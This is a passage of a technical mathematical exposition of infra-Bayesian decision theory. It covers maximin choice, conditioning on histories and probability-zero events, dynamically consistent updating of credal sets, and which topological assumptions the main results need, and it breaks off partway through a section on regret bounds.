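In the Ellsberg example, the chance of red from urn II lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent may bet on either colour and may toss a coin to decide, the least favourable chance of red is 0.5, and the value is $50. The least favourable chance of red is 0.4 if the agent can bet only on red, and 0.6 if it can bet only on black. Because this least favourable prior depends on the available bets, it is a tool for calculation more than a description of the agent's beliefs about the urn.

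We also cannot replace the maximin rule with Bayesian optimisation under ν*. When the chance of red is 0.5, every bet has an expected value of $50, including a bet on red alone, which guarantees only $40. Optimising under ν* narrows the candidates for a maximin choice, but it may leave some with much worse guarantees.

The exchange also helps in proofs about learning. An agent's expected regret is linear in its mixed strategy and in the prior over environments. Under the conditions above, with the roles of maximum and minimum reversed, the lowest achievable worst-case regret equals the highest value, over all priors, of the lowest achievable Bayesian regret. To show that some learner has regret at most r in every environment, it is enough to find, for each prior, a policy whose average regret under that prior is at most r. This is often easier because the policy may depend on the prior. The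 argument proves that a robust learner exists but does not construct one.

For credal hypotheses, the adversary picks both a hypothesis and an environment consistent with it, and regret is still linear in the learner's mixed strategy. Appel and Kosoy prove a related result for their decision-estimation coefficient. For any set-valued estimate of the environment, some ordinary probabilistic estimate consistent with it makes the coefficient at least as large as the set-valued estimate does, so they only need to bound the coefficient from above for probabilistic estimates.

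### When the environment can predict the agent's coin

As with the bets on urn II, randomising helps only if the environment can't predict the result. This is a strong assumption for an agent whose random number generator is part of the world it acts in, so infra-Bayesian texts usually let the agent choose deterministically. Swapping the order of the maximum and minimum can then change the value.

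Suppose matching pennies has a third action that always pays 0.3. A deterministic agent that picks 0 or 1 gets 0 in the worst case, so the maximin rule selects the third action. But if the environment's bit is 1 with probability r, one of the first two actions has an expected payoff of at least 1/2 for every r. The third action is therefore not Bayes-optimal under any prior, so no least favourable prior can justify it.

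The maximin rule still gives a clear answer here, because finding the best guarantee does not require convexity. The answer is also sensible if the environment can predict the agent. An agent that relied on a coin toss would expect 1/2 but receive 0 if the environment predicted the result. If the coin is private, however, the deterministic agent needlessly gives up 0.2.

If we again count "toss a fair coin and play the result" as a separate action, and include the result in the observation, the hypothesis can determine how far the agent trusts the coin. Suppose the environment foresees the toss with probability s and otherwise has no information about it. The new action then guarantees (1 − s)/2, so the agent should prefer it to the safe 0.3 only if s is below 0.4. The deterministic theory can therefore represent private randomness, unreliable randomness and everything in between.

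Appel and Kosoy instead prove their regret bounds assuming that nature can respond to the past and to the action the learner has just sampled, but cannot foresee later samples. Because nature responds to each sampled action separately, randomising cannot raise the worst-case value against which they measure regret, so that value is a maximum over single actions. Their algorithm still samples from a distribution over actions, chosen to balance reward against information, so the bounds do not cover an environment that can predict the algorithm's random number generator.

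## Conditioning on histories and on events of probability zero

An agent that has observed a finite history needs beliefs about how that history will continue. Bayes' rule supplies them if the history had positive probability. If the history had probability zero, the rule divides by zero, and the agent needs a different definition of conditional probability. When the agent's beliefs are a set of probability measures, conditioning is difficult even on histories of positive probability, because conditioning each measure separately can make the agent abandon its own plans.

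### Histories of positive probability

Let h be a finite history of length t, and let μ be a belief that gives h's cylinder set probability μ(h) > 0. Bayes' rule gives each event A the conditional probability

μ(A | h) = μ(A ∩ h) / μ(h),

where h in the numerator stands for its cylinder set. In the earlier table, the two histories that begin with action 0 and observation 1 have probabilities 0.30 and 0.20. Dividing by their total gives 0.6 and 0.4, which are the environment's own probabilities for the second step. In general, the factors for the steps in h cancel, so conditioning leaves the environment's later predictions and the policy's later instructions as they were.

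Conditioning on a finite history h is weak-* continuous wherever μ(h) > 0. The indicator function of a cylinder set is continuous, so if μₙ converges to μ, the numerator and denominator of every conditional expectation of a continuous function converge.

We can also bound how much an error grows. Let ν be a second belief, and let p be the larger of μ(h) and ν(h). Over the n steps after h, the total variation distance between the conditional beliefs is at most TVₜ₊ₙ/p. By the formula for the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance D, the beliefs about the continuation are then at most

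D(μ, ν) / (pγᵗ)

apart. The factor γᵗ appears because the steps after h now count from the present. In the running example, a history of five steps that is consistent with the policy has probability at least 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. For γ = 0.9, conditioning on it can therefore magnify an error by a factor of at most about 165.

### Evidence of probability zero

Suppose an agent's policy is to always press lever 1, and the agent considers what would happen if it pressed lever 2. Pressing lever 2 has probability 0 under the measure that the policy and the environment produce, so that measure doesn't determine the probabilities of what would follow, even though the environment specifies the probability of each observation after every history and action. The agent should therefore compute a separate measure for each policy instead of conditioning one measure on its own actions. If it conditioned,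 it could assign lever 2 a terrible outcome, avoid the lever for that reason and never discover the mistake.

Real-valued observations are harder to avoid. Each exact temperature, such as 20 degrees, usually has probability 0, but the agent is certain to observe one of them.

An entire infinite history also usually has probability 0. No agent finishes observing one, but we condition on one when we ask what an agent would learn from unlimited data. Suppose a coin's bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and we see every flip. The natural posterior assigns probability 1 to the bias being the long-run frequency of heads. But some sequences, such as the earlier one whose runs keep doubling in length, have no long-run frequency. The set of all such sequences has probability 0 under the prior, so the prior does not constrain what to believe after seeing one.

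### Regular conditional probabilities

We can define conditional beliefs for all values of an observation at once. Let Y be the observation, with distribution P_Y, and let X be what the agent wants to know. A regular conditional probability is a kernel κ that gives a probability measure κ(y, ·) for each value y, such that

P(X ∈ A and Y ∈ B) = ∫_B κ(y, A) dP_Y(y)

for all events A and B. Averaging the conditional beliefs over any set of observations therefore recovers the original probabilities. This decomposition of the joint distribution into P_Y and κ is called a disintegration. It reverses the step in which we combined a distribution over the past with a kernel for the next observation.

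Such a kernel exists when X and Y take values in standard Borel spaces, where only the measurable sets matter. To see why, let X be an infinite history over finite alphabets and Y a number between 0 and 1:

1. Divide the interval into 2ⁿ equal parts, and condition on the part that contains y. Bayes' rule applies for almost every y.
2. For each cylinder set, these conditional probabilities converge as n grows, except for a set of values y with probability 0. This follows from Joseph Doob's martingale convergence theorem.
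3. There are only countably many cylinder sets, so the exceptional values for all of them together still have probability 0.
4. For every other y, the limits are consistent, so they extend to exactly one measure on infinite histories. At the exceptional values, we can use any fixed measure.

The kernel is unique only up to a set of observations with probability 0, so two versions can disagree completely at a single reading of 20 degrees. If P_Y gives every nonempty open set positive probability, at most one version is weak-* continuous in y, because any two versions agree on a dense set, and continuous versions that agree on a dense set agree everywhere. Requiring continuity assumes that similar readings support similar beliefs, which is plausible for many instruments. Even with continuity, a zero-probability event alone does not determine a conditional probability.

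### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Suppose S and T are independent random numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an agent learns that S = T. What should it now believe about S?

If the agent observes that T − S = 0, its conditional distribution for S is uniform, with mean 1/2. If it observes that T/S = 1, its conditional density for S at s is 2s, with mean 2/3. The two observations describe the same event, T = S, and both answers come from continuous kernels.

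The disagreement comes from the different ways of approximating the event T = S. The points with |T − S| < ε form a strip of nearly constant width around the diagonal of the unit square. The points with |T/S − 1| < ε form a wedge whose width is proportional to S, so larger values of S receive more weight. As ε → 0, both regions shrink to the diagonal, but the difference in weight remains.

Émile Borel's original example uses a uniformly random point on a sphere. If we measure the point's longitude, we learn which half-circle from pole to pole it lies on, and the probability that it lies within 30 degrees of the equator is then 1/2. The distribution along the half-circle is not uniform because lines of longitude converge at the poles, so a thin band of longitudes has less area there than near the equator. A uniform distribution, which we might have expected because the half-circle looks the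 same everywhere along its length, would give 1/3.

Andrei Kolmogorov concluded that conditional probability given an isolated event of probability 0 makes no sense. It must be defined relative to a variable that the agent observes, and different variables can give different conditional probabilities for the same event, which is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Specifying the variable is a reasonable requirement for an agent, because its sensors determine which variable it has measured. With finite alphabets, the paradox cannot arise for finite histories of positive probability.

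### Surprises and limits of beliefs

We cannot always define beliefs after an impossible event as the limit of beliefs under which the event is unlikely. For every n, let μₙ give probability 1/n to a first observation of 1. If the first observation is 1, all later observations are 0 when n is even and 1 when n is odd. If the first observation is 0, so are all the others. The actions are always 0. As n grows, the probability of a first observation of 1 tends to 0, but the beliefs conditional on it alternate between two different histories and have no limit.

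As n grows, μₙ converges to certainty that every observation is 0. But conditioned on a first observation of 1, the beliefs alternate between certainty that the later observations are all 0 and certainty that they are all 1. So no choice of conditional belief for the limit makes conditioning continuous there.

A finer topology doesn't help. The total variation distance from μₙ to the limit is also 1/n, so the beliefs converge in the strongest sense discussed so far. The problem comes from dividing by a probability that tends to 0. If we restrict μₙ to the histories that begin with a 1 and don't rescale it, the result has mass 1/n, so it converges to the zero measure.

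Before the first observation, the discontinuity hardly affects a decision, because what happens after a 1 changes the expected value of a utility between 0 and 1 by at most 1/n. If a 1 does appear, this bound no longer applies, and the discontinuity can affect every later decision. Two agents can therefore start with almost identical priors and plans, yet disagree completely after observing a 1.

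### When two agents' beliefs merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that enough data can bring two agents' beliefs together. *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) states the theorem for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Let P be an agent's belief and Q another belief or the true distribution. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q, then with probability 1 under Q, the total variation distance between their conditional distributions tends to 0 as observations accumulate. The agreement extends to every future event, including events about the infinite long run.

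A slightly weaker version, in which the expected distance tends to 0, has a short proof. By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, Q has a density f with respect to P, so Q(A) = ∫_A f dP for every event A. Let fₜ be the conditional expectation of f under P given the first t observations. Then Q gives a finite history fₜ times the probability that P gives it, and the density of the conditional beliefs is f/fₜ. The expected total variation distance under Q after t observations is therefore exactly

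½ ∫ |f − fₜ| dP.

This tends to 0 by a theorem of Paul Lévy, because the observations eventually determine the whole sequence and f is a function of that sequence.

If P is a mixture that gives Q positive weight w, then P(A) is at least wQ(A) for every event A, so Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. Absolute continuity fails when P is the uniform prior over a coin's bias and Q is the distribution of a fair coin's flips. The event "the long-run frequency of heads is 0.5" has probability 1 under Q and 0 under P. Conditioning on any finite number of flips changes neither probability, so the total variation distance between the conditional distributions stays at 1.

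Yet this agent learns all that a discounting agent needs. Its beliefs about the bias q concentrate around 0.5, and D is at most the posterior average of |q − 0.5|, divided by 1 − γ. After 10,000 flips, that average is usually below 0.01, so for γ = 0.9, D is usually below 0.1, and it tends to 0 with more data. Absolute continuity is therefore needed only for agreement about events that no agent could ever verify, and an agent with a continuous utility can do without it.

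Pomatto and colleagues show that if P gives every finite history positive probability and its conditional beliefs merge with those of Q in total variation, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. How restrictive this condition is depends on what Q represents. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes two agents with different priors who agree on which events have probability 0. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) calls absolute continuity natural when the theorem is about one Bayesian expecting another's forecasts to approach its own, but restrictive in the game-theoretic setting the paper studies. If Q describes the true world and the agent is much smaller than the world, the condition is another version of the assumption that the prior already contains the truth.

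The theorem also needs countable additivity. Pomatto and colleagues consider finitely additive beliefs Q and R that differ but agree on every finite history, and let P be an equal mixture of them. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, but observing a finite history never shifts weight from R to Q, so P never merges with Q. This can't happen with countably additive measures on the Borel events, because their values on cylinder sets determine them.

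### Updating a set of beliefs

The obvious way to update a credal set is to condition each of its measures separately. Suppose there are three outcomes, x, y and z, and the credal set contains all mixtures of

μ₁ = (0.5, 0, 0.5) and μ₂ = (0, 0.25, 0.75).

The agent learns that the outcome isn't z. Conditioning turns μ₁ into certainty of x, μ₂ into certainty of y, and their mixtures into all the mixtures of these two certainties. The agent must now choose between option u, which gives 0.3 at x and 0.9 at y, and option v, which gives 0.6 at x and 0.4 at y. The worst case is 0.3 for u and 0.4 for v, so the agent picks v.

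But before it learned anything, the agent could have compared the plans "take u unless z occurs" and "take v unless z occurs". If z pays 0, the first plan has expected payoff 0.15 under μ₁ and 0.225 under μ₂, while the second has 0.3 and 0.1. The worst-case expected payoffs are 0.15 and 0.1, so the agent would have planned to take u. It then abandons this plan when it receives an observation that the plan already covered.

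Conditioning each measure separately discards the fact that the observation is twice as probable under μ₁ as under μ₂. It also discards the payoff at z, which affects which measure is the worst case for the whole plan. The infra-Bayesian update keeps both the relative probability and the payoff.

Let E be the agent's worst-case expectation functional, let L be the indicator function of the observed event, and let g be the utility the agent would have received if the event had not occurred. A utility f on the event then extends to the plan's total utility Lf + (1 − L)g. To agree with its earlier plans, the agent must rank the possible f by E(Lf + (1 − L)g). Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, so we can choose these constants to give f = 0 the value 0 and f = 1 the value 1:

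E(f | L, g) = [E(Lf + (1 − L)g) − E((1 − L)g)] / [E(L + (1 − L)g) − E((1 − L)g)].

If E is the expectation under a single measure μ, the terms with g cancel, which leaves Bayes' rule: the expectation of Lf divided by the probability of L. A Bayesian agent can therefore ignore what would have happened had it observed something else. For a set of measures, the terms with g don't cancel, because different plans can have different worst cases.

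In the example, g is the payoff at z. For g = 0, the numerators are 0.15 for u and 0.1 for v, and the denominator is 0.25. For g = 1, the two plans have worst cases 0.65 and 0.8, from which we subtract 0.5 before dividing by 0.5:

| Update | Value of u | Value of v |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| g = 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Each measure conditioned separately | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The preference reverses because the payoff at z determines which measure the agent has to guard against. If that payoff is 0, the agent guards against μ₂, which makes z most likely, so it protects its payoff at y and chooses u. If the payoff is 1, the agent guards against μ₁, so it protects its payoff at x and chooses v. The preference switches at g = 0.2, where both plans are worth 0.25. In each case, the agent does after the observation what it would have planned beforehand.

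Infra-Bayesian beliefs need a-measures, which pair a measure with a number for secured utility, because the result of the update is no longer a credal set. For g = 0, μ₁ becomes a measure of mass 2 at x and μ₂ a measure of mass 1 at y, which preserves the ratio of their likelihoods. For g = 1, μ₁ becomes a measure of mass 1 at x, and μ₂ becomes a measure of mass 0.5 at y together with a secured utility of 0.5.

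### Policies that affect the observation

When beliefs depend on the policy, the agent also has to remember what its policy would do after other observations. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, the choice made after an observation can affect whether that observation occurs. A driver finds a traveller in the desert and predicts, with 99% accuracy, whether the traveller would pay for the ride after reaching town. The driver gives the traveller a lift only if the prediction is that the traveller would pay. Let dying in the desert have utility 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5.

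A traveller who has reached town and simply conditions on being alive gets 0.4 for paying and 0.5 for refusing, and so refuses. With off-event utility 0, the infra-Bayesian update keeps the mass that each policy gives to survival, which is 0.99 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. The traveller then compares 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 with 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and pays. Rescaling both numbers by the same constant doesn't affect the choice.

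Dynamic consistency can also have odd results. Let A be a fair coin and B an independent coin of completely unknown bias. The agent holds a bet that pays 1 if A lands heads, and it learns that the coins match. If it conditions each measure separately, the chance of heads on A, which was exactly 1/2, can be anything from 0 to 1, an effect called dilation. If we instead take g to be the payoff of the same bet when the coins don't match, the updated value of the bet is 1, the same as that of a certain payoff of 1.

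The reason is that before the observation, upgrading the bet to a certain payoff whenever the coins match would not have improved the agent's guarantee. If B always lands heads, the coins match only when A lands heads. The bet already pays 1 then, so the upgrade adds nothing, and both plans guarantee 1/2. The updated number therefore measures an option's contribution to the original guarantee and is not a forecast of what the agent will now receive. Someone who thinks that only outcomes that are still possible should matter will find this unacceptable, but any ranking of the options other than the formula's sometimes contradicts the agent's earlier plan.

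### Why clopen events are special

The functional E is defined only for continuous utilities. If L is the indicator function of an event, Lf + (1 − L)g is continuous for every continuous f and g exactly when the event is clopen. With finite alphabets, the agent learns finite histories, whose cylinder sets are clopen, so requiring events to be clopen doesn't exclude anything the agent learns.

An exact temperature isn't a clopen event, but we can replace the indicator function with a likelihood. Suppose an instrument reports "20 degrees" with probability L(x) when the true state is x, where L is continuous. We add to the state a binary signal that equals 1 if the instrument gives this report and 0 otherwise. The event "the signal is 1" is clopen in the enlarged space. Given the state x, the expected utility of a plan is L(x)f(x) + (1 − L(x))g(x), so the update formula holds unchanged.

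Conditioning on an instrument's report also avoids the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox if the report has positive probability. An instrument that reports a small difference between two numbers has a different likelihood from one that reports a ratio near 1, so their reports count as different evidence in the formula. The topological condition thus requires a description of the sensor, which the agent needs anyway.

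### When the update is undefined

The denominator in the update formula is the difference between the guarantees of two plans, one that yields utility 1 everywhere on the event and one that yields 0 there. If this difference is 0, monotonicity implies that every f with values between 0 and 1 on the event gives the same guarantee. Nothing the agent does after the observation can improve its worst case, so the earlier plans provide no basis for choosing what to do.

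For a credal set and a sharp event, the denominator is the lowest probability of the event in the set if g = 0, and the highest if g = 1. In the example, these are 0.25 and 0.5. If we add the measure that gives z probability 1 to the credal set, the update with g = 0 becomes undefined because the lowest probability is now 0. With g = 1, the denominator is still 0.5. So, unlike with a single belief, an update can be undefined even when some measures in the set give the event positive probability.

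The update is continuous wherever the denominator is positive, because it is a ratio of expectations of continuous functions. A denominator near 0 magnifies errors just as a small μ(h) does.

An agent usually starts with a prior over several hypotheses. Let hypothesis i have prior weight wᵢ and functional Eᵢ, and let Pᵢ be its denominator in the update formula. Averaging the numerators and denominators separately gives

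E(f | L, g) = Σ wᵢPᵢEᵢ(f | L, g) / Σ wᵢPᵢ.

This looks like Bayes' rule for a prior over hypotheses, with Pᵢ in place of the probability of the evidence. The update removes any hypothesis with Pᵢ = 0, and it exists as long as at least one hypothesis with positive prior weight has Pᵢ > 0.

Suppose the credal set from the example and the single measure (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) each have prior weight 1/2. The single measure gives "not z" probability 0.6 whatever g is. The posterior weight of the credal set is 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29, if g = 0, and 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45, if g = 1. These weights depend on how much the agent's later choices matter under each hypothesis, as well as on the evidence for it. A hypothesis under which those choices make no difference loses all influence, even if it gave the observation probability 1. This is harmless for choosing an action, but it means we shouldn't read the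 weights as degrees of belief.

### Does repeated updating converge?

Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, study what happens when an agent repeatedly updates a credal set. An update can be any map from credal sets to credal sets, so it can incorporate evidence or predict the next state of a changing world. They show that, on a compact metric space, every update that is continuous in the Hausdorff distance has a fixed point, a credal set that the update leaves unchanged.

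Repeated updates may not converge to a fixed point, even if one exists. If the update replaces each bias q of a coin with 1 − q, the fair coin is a fixed point, but an agent that starts with the credal set {0.4} alternates between {0.4} and {0.6}. If the update strictly reduces the distance between any two different credal sets, it has exactly one fixed point, and every starting set converges to it. If the update multiplies distances by at most some factor below 1, convergence is geometric.

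For example, let a hidden state be 0 or 1. If it is 1 with probability p now, it will be 1 at the next step with probability a + p/2, where a may be anything from 0.2 to 0.3. An interval of probabilities [l, r] then becomes [0.2 + l/2, 0.3 + r/2]. If the agent starts in complete ignorance, its intervals are [0, 1], [0.2, 0.8], [0.3, 0.7] and so on, and they converge to [0.4, 0.6]. If it starts out certain that p = 0.5, its intervals widen to the same limit. As Caprio and colleagues stress, contraction brings different credal sets together but doesn't have to shrink any single one.

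This kind of convergence arises because the past's influence on the world fades. Bayesian learning has no such tendency. Caprio and colleagues consider an update that multiplies beliefs about a parameter by one of finitely many positive, continuous likelihoods and rescales them. The update is continuous, so it has fixed points, but these include certainty of any parameter value. Two agents certain of different values therefore never agree.

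Excluding dogmatic agents doesn't guarantee a contraction. The Hilbert projective distance between two positive densities is the logarithm of the largest value of their ratio divided by the smallest. Multiplying both densities by the same likelihood and rescaling them changes their ratio only by a constant factor, so the distance stays the same. An earlier version of the paper claimed that this update was a strict contraction, but the current version uses it as an example of continuity without contraction.

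In actual learning, the update also changes with each observation. For updates that preserve inclusion between credal sets, Caprio and colleagues construct a lower and an upper sequence of sets that enclose every trajectory, whatever the order of the updates. If both sequences have the same limit and the maps that generate them are continuous, every trajectory converges to that limit. But a limit that doesn't depend on the observations can't represent what the agent has learned from them. The theorems also assume that every update returns a credal set, so they don't directly cover the infra-Bayesian update, whose results can have unequal masses and secured utility.

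## Which infra-Bayesian results need the topology

Many theorems of infra-Bayesianism assume that something is compact, closed or continuous. To find out whether such an assumption restricts agents or only shortens a proof, we can ask three questions about it:

1. Does it still exclude anything when the horizon and the alphabets are finite?
2. Does the theorem survive a change to another reasonable topology, such as total variation?
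3. If we drop the assumption, does the theorem fail for some agent we can describe, or does it only need a longer proof?

With a finite horizon and finite alphabets, there are finitely many histories and finitely many deterministic policies. A measure is then a finite list of numbers, and all norms on such lists give the same topology. Every utility function and every belief function is automatically continuous. The answers for six central results are as follows:

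| Result | Assumption | What breaks without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A best policy exists | Policies form a compact space, and worst-case value is upper semicontinuous | In the waiting game, every policy is worse than some other | A real constraint, unless a nearly best policy is enough |
| Infradistributions correspond one to one to functionals | The functional is continuous, and the set is closed | Some functionals come from no set, even when there is only one history | Continuity is a real constraint; closedness is a convention |
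| Updating an infradistribution gives another one | The updated set is closed | A worst case may be missing, but no expectation changes | A convenience |
| Every member of a set lies above a minimal point | The set is closed | Minimal points may be missing, but no expectation changes | A convenience, and Zorn's lemma is unnecessary |
| Belief functions are continuous | The influence of distant choices on the present fades uniformly | A best policy may not exist, and finite parts may not determine the hypothesis | A real constraint on predictors |
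| A Bayes-optimal policy learns every learnable countable class | Every law in the class has positive prior weight | The agent may ignore a law of weight 0 forever | No topology needed |

### Best policies and continuous hypotheses

Among finitely many policies, one always has the highest worst-case value, whatever the utility and the hypothesis. On infinite histories, an agent with discounted utility and a fixed set of environments also has a best policy. This result is stated without a topology, so changing the topology can't make it false. But the usual proof fails under total variation, because no causal law is continuous in that topology if the agent has at least two actions. A finer topology makes more functions continuous but fewer sets compact, and the proof needs both continuity and compactness.

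Requiring belief functions to be continuous excludes none of them at a finite horizon, but their Lipschitz constants can be large. Suppose a predictor fills the first box only if the agent will one-box in all H rounds. A policy that always one-boxes and a policy that two-boxes only in the last round are at distance γᴴ⁻¹, while the resulting beliefs are at distance 1. For γ = 0.9 and H = 100, the distance between the beliefs is about 33,900 times the distance between the policies. This ratio is finite for every H but grows without limit as H increases.

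### Duality, updating and minimal points

The duality between sets and functionals needs continuity even on a space with a single history, where a utility function is just a number u. Let h(0) = 0 and h(u) = 1 for every u > 0. This h is concave, monotone and normalised. But if a pair (m, b) scores at least 1 for every positive u, then b is at least 1, so the pair also scores at least 1 at u = 0. Since h(0) = 0, no set of pairs can produce h. Requiring continuity therefore excludes an agent that values all positive utilities equally but above zero utility.

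Closedness has less content. Suppose there are two outcomes, x and y, and let

h(f) = ½f(x) + ½√(f(x)f(y)).

The minimal points of the corresponding set have b = 0, mass (1 + a)/2 at x and mass 1/(8a) at y, for every a > 0. The agent now learns that the outcome is x, and it would have received utility 0 at y. Before rescaling, the update keeps only the masses at x, which come arbitrarily close to ½ without reaching it, so the updated set isn't closed even though there are only two outcomes. Adding the missing limit point, with mass ½ at x, doesn't change any expectation, because expectations are infima.

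We can avoid the issue by updating the functional instead. If the likelihood L and the off-event utility g are continuous, the update formula preserves concavity, monotonicity and continuity. The updated functional then corresponds to a closed set by the duality theorem.

Appel and Kosoy used Zorn's lemma to prove that minimal points exist, and weak-* compactness gave a more direct proof, but compactness isn't needed either. We start from any member of a set of sa-measures that is closed in total variation. At step n, we subtract an sa-measure without leaving the set, so that the score for the constant utility ½ comes within 2⁻ⁿ of the lowest score still reachable. The total variation norm of the subtracted measure, plus its number b, is at most four times the drop in score. Since scores can't be negative, the drops have a finite sum. The sequence therefore converges in norm, and its limit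 is a minimal point.

### Learning a countable class

Suppose an agent has a non-dogmatic prior over causal laws Λ₀, Λ₁, Λ₂, …, meaning that every law Λᵢ has a weight wᵢ > 0. A policy is Bayes-optimal for this prior if it maximises the weighted average of its worst-case values under the laws. By the theorem, if this class of laws is learnable, any family of Bayes-optimal policies, one for each γ, learns it.

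Let Rᵢ(π) be the regret of policy π under law i, which lies between 0 and 1. The proof has three steps:

1. Because the class is learnable, there are policies π_γ for which every Rᵢ(π_γ) tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. Their average regret Σ wᵢRᵢ(π_γ) also tends to 0. The laws after the kth contribute at most their total weight, which is small for large k, and the first k terms each tend to 0. This is the dominated convergence theorem for sums.
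2. The best achievable value under each law doesn't depend on the policy that the agent follows. A policy that maximises average value therefore also minimises average regret, so the Bayes-optimal policy π*_γ has average regret at most Σ wᵢRᵢ(π_γ).
3. No regret is negative, so for every law j, wⱼRⱼ(π*_γ) is at most this average. Dividing by wⱼ shows that Rⱼ(π*_γ) tends to 0.

For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and suppose that some policy has regret at most 0.01 under each of the first seven laws. Its average regret is then below 0.018, so the Bayes-optimal policy has regret below 0.15 under the third law, which has weight 1/8. The guarantee is weaker for laws with less weight. The weights can be degrees of belief, but we can also use them to make regret count for less under complex laws that take longer to learn.

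The proof uses only countability and bounded regret. We need topology to show that a Bayes-optimal policy exists, but the proof also works with a policy whose average value is within 1 − γ of the least upper bound. It also works for a growing finite horizon if we replace the limit in γ with a limit in the number of rounds.

The prior must give positive weight to every law, not just to every neighbourhood of a law. Suppose lever A always pays ½. In environment eₙ, lever B pays 1 for its first n presses and 0 afterwards, while in e_∞ it always pays 1. An agent can learn this class by pressing B until it pays 0, then pressing A from then on. Now let the prior give eₙ weight 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2, …, and e_∞ weight 0. However often B has paid, it pays again with probability only 0.1, so the Bayes-optimal policy always presses A. As γ approaches 1, its regret tends to 0 in every eₙ but stays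 at ½ in e_∞.

Yet the environments eₙ converge to e_∞, since no policy can distinguish them in the first n steps. A late failure of lever B hardly matters for a fixed γ, but it matters more as γ approaches 1, so closeness in the weak-* topology does not protect a patient agent from such a failure.

Since the weights add up to 1, only countably many can be positive. The theorem therefore doesn't cover uncountable classes, although a Bayesian may still learn some of them, such as coins of unknown bias.

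### Measurable utilities

We could take expectations of all bounded measurable utilities instead of only continuous ones. An agent could then update on any Borel event, including events that no finite history settles. But by duality, we would also have to accept measures that are only finitely additive.

One advantage of allowing finitely additive beliefs is that any closed set of them contains a worst case for every bounded measurable utility, because the set of all such beliefs is compact in the topology where the probability of every event converges. For example, for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, take a belief that is certain of a disaster at step n. These beliefs have a finitely additive limit point that gives disaster probability 1 overall, but probability 0 of happening by any given step. An agent that cares only about avoiding disaster then has a worst belief, which it lacked before.

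However, this belief agrees on every finite history with the belief that disaster never happens. Finite histories no longer determine probabilities, so no amount of data could separate the two hypotheses. Worst cases exist more often in this theory, but a best policy still may not exist, because the waiting game has a measurable utility.

### The replacement topology

Appel later replaced the topologies on utilities and infradistributions. Utilities fₙ now converge to f if they are uniformly bounded and converge to f uniformly on every compact set. This is exactly what is needed for the expectation of fₙ under μₙ to converge to that of f under μ whenever μₙ converges weak-* to μ. On a compact space, this is ordinary uniform convergence, so the change affects only non-compact spaces.

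The change repaired the duality theorem on Polish spaces, which had failed for the limit inferior of f(n). The missing condition is that h(fₖ) must decrease to h(f) whenever continuous utilities fₖ decrease pointwise to a continuous f. Any functional that comes from a set of a-measures meets this condition, because each pair's score decreases to its limit and we can take the two infima in either order. The limit inferior and the jump at u = 0 in the one-history example both violate it.

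Compact almost-support, which had looked like a technical addition, also has a better justification now. A slightly weaker form of it, in which the compact set may depend on the bound on utilities, is equivalent to continuity of the functional in the new topology.

The new distance between infradistributions gives less weight to utilities with large values than the old one did. On the one-history space, let h(u) = u and hₙ(u) = min(u, n), which approaches h as n grows. The old distance divided the difference at u by |u| for large u, so hₙ stayed at distance 1 from h. The new one divides by u², so their distance is 1/(4n). For utilities between 0 and 1, hₙ and h are identical for every n ≥ 1, so this change cannot affect the decisions of an agent whose utilities are limited to that range.

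*LBIT Proofs 7 Propositions 48 52* showed that infradistributions on a Polish space form a Polish space under the earlier metric, and Appel states that this also holds under the new topology. If the underlying space is compact, so is the space of infradistributions. For utilities restricted to the range from 0 to 1, Appel left open whether the space of infradistributions is Polish, except when the underlying space is compact, as is the space of all histories over finite alphabets. The proofs of these later results run to 115 pages, which Appel offered only on request, so they have had less scrutiny than the original theorems.

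### Domain theory

Domain theory is a branch of mathematics that describes computations through partial orders of information. The six digits that a running program has printed so far give less information than its completed output. We can order finite and infinite histories in the same way, placing each history below all its extensions. A set of histories is open in the Scott topology if it contains every extension of each of its members and at least one finite beginning of each infinite history in it. Restricting these open sets to infinite histories gives exactly the open sets of the product topology.

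The utilities are different. Numbers also have a Scott topology, whose open sets are the rays above each number, and a utility that is continuous in this topology only has to be lower semicontinuous. We can read its value at a finite history as the utility already guaranteed there. The theory thus admits "a 1 ever appears", but not "disaster never happens". It also admits the waiting game, so the theorem on best policies doesn't carry over, but duality does. Appel extended duality to a class of domains with countable bases, using a version of the Hahn–Banach theorem by Walter Roth.

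Credal sets also have an information order, in which smaller sets are higher. If an update preserves inclusion and the intersections of decreasing sequences, we can start from complete ignorance and apply it repeatedly. The sets shrink, and their intersection is the least informative fixed point. In the earlier example of repeated updating, this again gives the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for the hidden state. The method doesn't need a contraction, but the fixed point it finds can be uninformative. For example, if the update replaces each bias q with 1 − q, the fixed point is complete ignorance.

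The fixed point can also change discontinuously as the update varies. If an update moves every bias a fraction 1/n of the way towards 0.5, the intersection contains only 0.5, for every n. In the limit, the update moves nothing, and the fixed point is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Domain theory guarantees only a one-sided form of continuity.

Appel wanted to represent this kind of uncertainty about the result of any computation, including one that never finishes. Aryal and colleagues point to related 2026 work by Edalat and co-authors, who use domain theory to study how credal sets can be refined and converge.

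### Regret bounds for finitely many rounds

The 2025 regret bounds of Appel and Kosoy concern T rounds, each with one action, one observation and a known reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns a credal set of observation distributions to each action. Nature may choose any distribution from that set in each round, and its choice may depend on the past. If f_M(a) is the worst-case expected reward of action a, the regret under M is the largest value of

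T · max_a f_M(a) − (expected total reward)

over all environments consistent with M.

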